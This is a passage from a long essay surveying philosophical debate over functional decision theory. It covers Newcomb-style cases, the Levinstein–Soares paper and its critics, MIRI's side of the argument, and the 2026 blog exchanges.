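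MacAskill's example is weaker than it looks. An Englishman who knows that the predictor relies only on nationality, and never fills the box for the English, knows that his box is empty. As one commenter observed, EDT, like FDT, would then recommend taking both boxes. For EDT to recommend one box while FDT recommends two, MacAskill needs a predictor who relies on something the agent cannot observe, such as a gene.

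Demski agreed that FDT seemed to recommend two boxes more often than its supporters would like, but thought it unclear that one should take only one box when the predictor's methods are so crude. He also suggested that some correlations might count. For example, a Scot might take two boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots have read. If he imagines deciding differently, perhaps he should imagine the other readers deciding differently too, although that might not be enough to change the prediction.

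Demski was describing what he would want from a theory of such suppositions, but nobody had one. The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* explains why ordinary probabilities cannot take the place of one. Suppose Fiona asks what she would expect if she learned that her function outputs "one box". In the gene case, this would be evidence that she has the favourable gene, so she would take one box. Learning that her function outputs "smoke" would likewise be evidence that she has the lesion, so she would refuse to smoke. FDT would then lose the advantage over EDT that its authors claimed.

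MacAskill also objected that FDT's advice would change abruptly. If a simple physical cause of the correlation were gradually made more like a person making predictions, at some point a tiny change would switch the advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski and Vaniver replied that decisions often work like this. Someone choosing the cheaper of two hotels will switch when one price moves by a penny. But at that point the two hotels are almost equally good, whereas MacAskill's objection was about a jump in whether the correlation matters at all under FDT.

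His deepest objection concerns what it means for two devices to run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that gives the same outputs, except that it shows a minus sign only when the first does not. If the foreign calculator's minus sign has its usual meaning, the device works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If the minus sign marks positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill argues that there are only two physical processes, with no further fact about which description is right. Since Fiona's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor ran her algorithm, there would also be no fact about what FDT recommends.

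One commenter answered that the notation is irrelevant, because if Fiona's simulation outputs "deux boîtes" whenever she outputs "two boxes", she can translate and choose accordingly. This addresses the calculator example but not MacAskill's more general worry. On most accounts of computation, one can interpret the same physical process as many different algorithms, given a suitable translation. If part of the US economy happened to match Fiona's algorithm, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

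Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must avoid this result and that FDT has no such account yet. He thought he needed facts about computation anyway, because whether an organism is suffering seemed to him to depend on which computations occur in it. A philosopher who rejects that view of the mind has less reason to expect such facts to exist.

### Death in Damascus

During this argument, Levinstein and Soares were trying to publish *Cheating Death in Damascus*. There they rely less on Newcomb's problem, on which people's intuitions differ, and look for cases where they expect readers to agree.

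Levinstein and Soares argue against EDT using XOR Blackmail, a case Soares and Fallenstein had published in 2015. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying has no effect on whether the termites are there.

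CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Levinstein and Soares write *t* for the probability of termites and calculate FDT's expected values as follows:

```
pay:      -$1,001,000 × t  -  $1,000 × (1 - t)
refuse:   -$1,000,000 × t
```

In this calculation, refusing is $1,000 better whatever *t* is. The first line wrongly includes the payment when there are termites, since a woman who would pay gets no letter in that case and pays nothing. With this error corrected, refusing is still better, by $1,000 × (1 − *t*).

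They begin their case against CDT with a version of Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death goes to the other city. He values his life at $1,000. Death chose a city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of where the man would be, and cannot change that choice.

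CDT gives unstable advice here. If the man is 90% sure that he will stay, he is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 to him and fleeing $899. But as he becomes more inclined to flee, he expects Death in Aleppo more, and staying starts to look better. On James Joyce's account, he should keep revising his probabilities until both options look equally good, which happens when he is 50.05% sure of staying. Joyce then permits either choice. Levinstein and Soares assume that he decides by flipping a mental coin weighted to match, and that Death can predict the flip. He always dies, and almost half the time he also pays $1 to flee. Under FDT, he supposes that Death's prediction would match whatever he decided, so he stays. He still dies, but he doesn't pay the $1.

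They then turn to a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the man can buy a truly random coin, whose result Death cannot predict, and use it to choose the city. Without the coin he is certain to die, and with it he has an even chance of living. CDT still recommends against buying it, because whatever he believes about where Death is, at least one city has an expected value of $500 or more, while the coin's is $499. Under FDT both cities are worth nothing, so he buys the coin.

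In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu defends CDT's answer. Lu argues that Ahmed's story needs an explanation of how Death predicts so well, and that supplying one makes the intuition for buying the coin doubtful. Levinstein and Soares grant that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case meant to count against every standard version.

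In Death on Olympus, the man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Immortality is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. His net payoffs in dollars are:

| He goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
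| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Going to either city causally dominates climbing Olympus, because climbing is worse wherever Death is. CDT therefore forbids climbing, so Carl goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. Fiona expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs the mountain and gets $500. EDT also recommends climbing, though Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that it does so for the wrong reason.

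Carl predictably does worse in Olympus, as he does in Newcomb's problem. A philosopher who takes both boxes because that is better whatever the predictor has done can stay off the mountain for the same reason.

The final two cases concern traits that affect the agent's choice. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. On the paper's reading, a psychopath is someone disposed to do such things, so Fiona reasons that she would be one if she pressed the button, and she refrains.

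In Joyce's Murder Lesion, an agent can shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10 and missing him is worth −30. Twenty percent of people have a lesion that makes them bolder but makes their hands shake. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and all of them miss. Of those who don't, 10% shoot, and all of them hit. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT gives no answer until we specify how the lesion affects the decision. In the version they work out, the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's reasoning. When her reasoning controls the act, her chance of having the lesion is still 20%. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10, or 2, so FDT recommends it.

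Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who do not, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Defenders of CDT say much the same about the empty box in Newcomb's problem. Yet in the same discussion, Levinstein and Soares call it irrational that CDT agents do predictably worse when the lesion and shooting are almost perfectly correlated. They need a way to tell which losses count against a theory, and that again depends on which correlations count.

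### From workshop to journal

Soares and Levinstein presented the paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and noted that a poll had once ranked the journal second in the field for quality. The paper appeared in May 2020 (volume 117, issue 5, pages 237 to 266), with Levinstein now the first author.

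The claims in *Cheating Death in Damascus* became more cautious before publication. Soares and Levinstein (2017) wrote in the workshop abstract that EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples". An anonymised later draft keeps "fatal", but in the published paper Levinstein and Soares (2020) say only that both "face counterexamples". They also dropped the abstract's last sentence, which said that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Kocurek cites the published paper for this admission, so it must still appear there.

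They also changed their account of prediction. In the workshop version, Soares and Levinstein said that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent or a similar one. In the anonymised draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death may look the man up in a reliable appointment book, and the book's entry still depends on the man's algorithm. But if a predictor goes only by eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, a blue-eyed follower of FDT also takes two boxes. Soares and Levinstein thus accept the kind of verdict MacAskill held against the theory. They say one can partly infer such dependencies from the agent's conditional probabilities, and leave the general rule to future work.

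Schwarz had refereed the other paper, but this one avoids some of his complaints and not others. The anonymised draft clearly states that Fiona supposes a different output of her algorithm, not a different bodily act, though the slip in XOR Blackmail comes from mixing the two. It makes no claim to Joyce's representation theorem. It engages with CDT in more detail, drawing on Lewis, Joyce, Arntzenius and Skyrms as well as Pearl, and it replaces the smoking lesion with a case to which the tickle defence does not apply. The 2017 workshop version already had most of these features, so they were not responses to his review. His complaint about counterpossibles still stands. So does his complaint about precedents, since the draft mentions Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier in a single sentence and leaves out Fisher.

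The draft also avoids the advice that Schwarz and MacAskill found most objectionable, by omitting ordinary blackmail, transparent boxes and Parfit's driver. The agent in its cases never knows the state of the world before she chooses, so none of them tests Guaranteed Payoffs. According to a note, the authors' favoured version of FDT differs in a few more important ways that "need not concern us here". The workshop version of the note refers readers to Wei Dai's work.

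### Later use, and Levinstein's own view

Philosophers have cited the published paper without adopting its theory. Kocurek uses FDT, as presented there and by Yudkowsky and Soares, to study counterpossibles. David Lewis had used Newcomb's problem to argue that EDT recommends managing the news instead of improving the world. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with his criticism of EDT but not with his example, since FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box.

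Levinstein himself seems to have been only loosely committed to FDT. A University of Illinois profile from his time as an assistant professor calls him a proponent of FDT "on some days". In a 2023 proof of the paper on EDT, Isaacs and Levinstein refer to the flaws of FDT and cohesive decision theory, "whatever they may be", a phrase that a convinced supporter would be unlikely to use. The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* originally counted him as the only academic decision theorist who accepted FDT. Its author then corrected the number to zero, explaining that Levinstein does not adopt the theory.

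## MIRI's complaints about academic decision theory and the answers to them, up to 2026

MIRI's side argues that philosophers did not take up FDT because they judge decision theories by the wrong standard. Defenders of CDT accept that in some problems rational agents predictably end up poorer than irrational ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think this should count against a theory of rationality. They argue that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they add, "Imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones", in case the loved ones adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

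Buck Shlegeris, who did research and outreach at MIRI, was blunter about the profession in 2019. He felt he understood Schwarz's and MacAskill's criticisms but still found them unpersuasive. In his experience, philosophers were often ineffective at answering the philosophical questions he cared about. Here the question was how to write down a decision theory that would have good results if someone built an agent that used it, and he thought few academics were interested in that. He conceded that Schwarz was probably right that the paper neglected earlier philosophy.

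His colleague Rob Bensinger thought the mistake was in how philosophers think about choice and control. Some of them feel that rationality obliges them to take both boxes, even though they wish it did not. Bensinger argued that they could stop feeling this obligation if they found the flaw in the reasoning behind it, and that imagining copies and predictors helps to expose that flaw. He also admitted that MIRI was not very good at talking to philosophers and had put less effort into it than he wished.

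### The standard and the method

MacAskill answers the argument about the daughter with a comparison to chess. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Philosophers likewise distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, the method an agent should use to decide. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still advise people almost never to lie, because they will do more good that way than by calculating each time.

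Philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria, but the argument about the daughter concerns a procedure. MacAskill therefore found it odd that the paper compares the three theories as rivals. He also doubted that any of them is the best procedure everywhere. If predictors who died long ago had left boxes for the daughter, he would hope that she followed FDT or EDT when he did not know what was in the boxes, and CDT when he did. In a world that burns followers of FDT at the stake, he would prefer any other theory. Since no human brain could do the calculations at every moment, he thought the best procedure for a person would be a set of rough rules.

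Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the same distinction to AI. He was sympathetic to CDT as a criterion but did not want anyone to build an AI that always acts as CDT recommends, and he doubted that the other CDT supporters he knew wanted this either. As a criterion, CDT recommends building whatever agent will have the best effects, usually one that takes one box. The two camps may therefore disagree little about what to build. Garfinkel thought MIRI had contributed to the confusion. The FDT paper's abstract presents it as a study of "normative principles", so philosophers understandably read FDT as a criterion and criticised it as one.

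One can turn FDT into a criterion of rationality that does compete with CDT. In Garfinkel's version, an act is rational only if the best procedure would have chosen it, and the best procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it all her life. Bensinger placed MIRI's work in the "success-first" tradition that Preston Greene describes, which judges theories in roughly this way. He also argued that what makes a decision good is the same in a brain and in a machine, just as arithmetic is the same for a person and a calculator. Garfinkel agreed, but said he was distinguishing what makes a decision rational from which method an agent should use to decide, and that both questions apply to people and machines.

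MacAskill's alternative, *global CDT*, applies the causal standard to everything one can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act is to defect, but the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, for example if she will face many such situations or others can tell what she is like. Global CDT draws the same distinction in blackmail and Parfit's driver. On this view, parents have a reason to want a cooperative daughter, although she acts irrationally out of a rational disposition each time she cooperates.

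In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski rejected this split, holding that the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best act. He also pointed out that global CDT can evaluate an algorithm's output. In Bomb, the best output is "Left" if changing the output also changes what the predictor's simulation does. MacAskill can grant this and still deny that the agent in front of the bomb should take Left, since he allows different verdicts on outputs and acts.

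### Who gets the most utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence for FDT is that its followers get more utility than followers of rival theories. MacAskill found that their paper sometimes measures this by utility over a lifetime, sometimes by the average if an agent faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes by expected utility, without specifying when the agent forms the expectation. The choice of measure can reverse the result. Across everyone who enters the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, followers of FDT do far better on average than followers of CDT, but among those who find the million in box B, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more.

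Schwarz preferred to compare the theories' results over many different problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By that test, he wrote, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admitted he could not prove his test was the right one.

Restricting the comparison to "fair" problems does not settle the matter. A fair problem is supposed to be one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, and Schwarz asked what kind of dependence this is. If it means correlation, EDT will often come out ahead. If it means what would happen if the agent acted differently, a defender of CDT will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

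James, the commenter who had challenged Schwarz on blackmail, suggested treating decision problems like automated software tests. Each problem would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory would pass if it chose the highest-scoring strategy. He claimed that only FDT passes every test. Writing a problem this way forces the writer to specify details such as how often a blackmailer errs. But as Schwarz replied, someone still has to decide what counts as passing. Different theories will pass depending on whether the program scores the whole game or starts when the demand arrives.

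Wei Dai describes a harder case for FDT in his post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Most members of a population follow UDT or a similar theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and the followers of CDT do better. Take the prison terms from Schwarz's version, and suppose that 90% of the prisoners follow FDT and 10% follow CDT. Their expected sentences are:

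```
FDT, stays silent:   0.9 × 1 year   +  0.1 × 10 years  =  1.9 years
CDT, confesses:      0.9 × 0 years  +  0.1 × 5 years   =  0.5 years
```

FDT still recommends silence, because if its output were "confess", everyone would confess and serve five years. Nobody in this case rewards or punishes prisoners for the theory they follow, and each prisoner's sentence depends only on what the two of them do. A defender of FDT can reply that in a population of only FDT followers, everyone would serve one year, while in a population of only CDT followers, everyone would serve five. That is true, but the dispute is over whether a single prisoner should reason as if she were choosing for the whole population.

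The critics are also mistaken about who gets more utility in the smoking lesion. If the lesion doesn't influence which theory people hold, followers of EDT and FDT get cancer equally often, and followers of FDT also get to smoke. Yet the 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* claims that followers of EDT end up better off because they smoke less and so have better health on average. MacAskill similarly hopes that a daughter who may carry a cancer gene follows EDT. The essay argues more convincingly that each theory wins by its own measure, since CDT earns the most utility when utility is measured causally and EDT earns the most when it is measured evidentially.

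### Would CDT choose its own replacement?

Demski denied that the theories are on equal terms here. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argued that in many of the paper's problems, followers of CDT and EDT would choose to switch to FDT, while followers of FDT would choose to keep it. The reasoning is the same as when Carl binds himself, before the prediction, to take one box. If the predictor has not yet examined a follower of CDT, adopting a procedure that takes one box causes the predictor to fill box B, so CDT recommends the change.

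Demski's result shows that CDT is not always the best procedure, even by its own standard. Anyone who thinks we should train people or machines to follow CDT in every situation has to answer it. But most academic defenders of CDT already accept the point, and it does not refute CDT as a criterion. Utilitarianism, similarly, might be true even if people did more good by not believing it. To conclude that CDT is false, one needs the further premise that a correct criterion must recommend following itself. Demski accepts something like this premise, but MacAskill does not.

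CDT also would not choose FDT as its replacement. If the predictor examined the agent last week, nothing she installs today can affect the prediction. By CDT's standard, she should install a procedure that takes one box if the prediction has not yet been made and both boxes if it has. MIRI's side calls such a procedure "Son-of-CDT".

FDT does not always endorse itself either. If someone will punish everyone who still follows FDT tomorrow, an agent who follows it today would do best to switch. Defenders can call this problem unfair, but then the argument from self-endorsement needs the same missing definition of fairness as the argument from utility. Demski was cautious about whether FDT fully endorses itself, and claimed only that CDT and EDT clearly do not.

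### Predictors, precision and peer review

Another complaint is that academic theories cannot cope with agents whom others can copy or predict. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, gives the example of a predictor that runs the same program once before an agent chooses and once after. A follower of CDT expects the two predictions to match. But when she weighs her options, she treats neither prediction as linked to her choice, however often she has seen both match it.

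The post cites a 2021 paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly* by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which such an agent willingly takes a bet that loses money on average. In a bet of this kind, for example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain money, so the agent must think that one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing the $3. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, so the agent buys it. But the box it buys contains money only 25% of the time, so on average the agent pays $1 for 75 cents.

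The bet is evidence against CDT, but it doesn't favour FDT over EDT, which also recommends buying nothing. Its publication in a philosophy journal also counts against the charge that academics ignore predictable agents. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* lists further academic work, going back to 2004, on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. None of the researchers it names follows FDT.

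Demski also thought that the older theories have a hidden difficulty that is explicit in FDT. FDT has no general method for working out what would happen if a function had a different output, but CDT also takes a description of causes as given, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in his work on timeless decision theory. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski went further and argued that if physics is mathematics at bottom, even supposing that an agent had moved differently means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Another commenter answered that a mathematical model of a physical system already determines what would follow if one suddenly changed the system's state. CDT may require no more than that, whereas FDT requires an account of which other functions would change along with the agent's own.

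Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that she found functional, timeless and updateless decision theory much less clear than CDT and EDT, because nobody had written them up as rigorously. She was unsure whether they were a real competitor or only intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

Dai, who was never on MIRI's staff, largely came to agree. He had wondered why almost no philosophy professor spoke well of his ideas, and whether academia had enormous blind spots. When another LessWrong user raised Greaves's point, he answered that neither he nor anyone else had found a rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems. He also disliked writing academic papers.

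In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that MIRI had "perhaps mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance, and that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of thought as evidence that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised. His list of open problems includes how people, who cannot read their own source code, should reason about whether their decisions match other people's. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

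Dai had also suggested that outsiders might avoid journals because getting a paper through review takes a lot of time, a leading journal may accept fewer than one in ten submissions, and publication may bring little attention from people able to build on the work. Someone who had worked on MIRI's mathematics disagreed and advised joining the academic conversation on its own terms. The history of the two FDT papers gives both views some support. Publication in the *Journal of Philosophy* brought citations but no known converts, but Schwarz's report identified faults in the longer paper that are still in the arXiv version.

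In 2022, after James had called Schwarz's supposed technical errors "very concerning", Schwarz gave another reason for FDT's poor reception. Speaking anecdotally, he said he thought academics were put off by "the hubris with which it is usually defended", and that they value discussions in which each side engages with the other's arguments. This criticism fits James's comment better than it fits Shlegeris and Bensinger, who both admitted faults on MIRI's side. Schwarz had himself called FDT's advice "insane".

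### The exchanges of 2026

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, revived the argument in June 2026. It reports that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT and concludes that readers should distrust a view that nearly every expert rejects after long consideration. The claim about academics is the author's impression, not a survey result. The long consideration is also hard to document, since academics have published few detailed assessments of FDT. Some readers objected that the essay left out philosophers who work at AI companies. One claimed that many of the best of them accept some form of FDT, but named none.

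*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is a post by a writer who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist and who asked to be counted as a supporter. It concedes that FDT as originally stated relies on an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms, and it proposes a replacement. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision-making once she relabels the inputs and outputs, and estimates how likely each match is to be real. If acting on a match has a higher expected value than following CDT, she acts on it. Suppose she is sure that box B is empty unless the predictor is running her algorithm. At Newcomb's usual stakes, she takes only box B if she thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that the predictor is running it.

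This deals with MacAskill's two calculators, which match once one relabels the minus sign. It also gives the agent no reason to worry about the US economy, because nobody has found a match there that she could use. But it does not explain why she should treat her choice as fixing what a matching process did in the past, and defenders of CDT reject that step. The post compares FDT's most shocking advice to refusing to pay a ransom. A company known to refuse will suffer fewer attacks, but it will lose heavily when an attacker misjudges it. The author does not think the word "rational" can settle whether to judge the policy or the single decision.

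*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on 8 July, would let philosophers keep their use of the word "rational". It invites readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who has made it pays Parfit's driver out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that paying is irrational. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study when to bind oneself to irrational ones. The author claims that commitment theory gives the same practical advice as FDT, and prefers it to global CDT partly because it reduces many judgements about rules and characters to one principle.

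Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has published on FDT, drew a similar distinction in response. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. His view complicates the essay's count of zero, although he does not accept FDT's claim about acts.

Yudkowsky rejected both positions as common misunderstandings. He told Easwaran that FDT holds the algorithm fixed and evaluates its possible outputs, rather than comparing different algorithms. He objected to the great commitment on the grounds that a follower of CDT who makes it becomes Son-of-CDT, which loses every race to commit first. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If one has already bound herself to demand $9, the other will accept $1 if he takes that commitment as fixed. The person who proposed the great commitment replied that the difference hardly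 matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the great commitment from FDT.

Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, he argued that it makes no sense to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational before we have ruled out a better account, on which we should simply always do what is rational. The post's author partly agreed, having offered the proposal mainly as an easier place to start the conversation. In the introduction to a series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the same author holds that the full theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and promises to argue that they are true.
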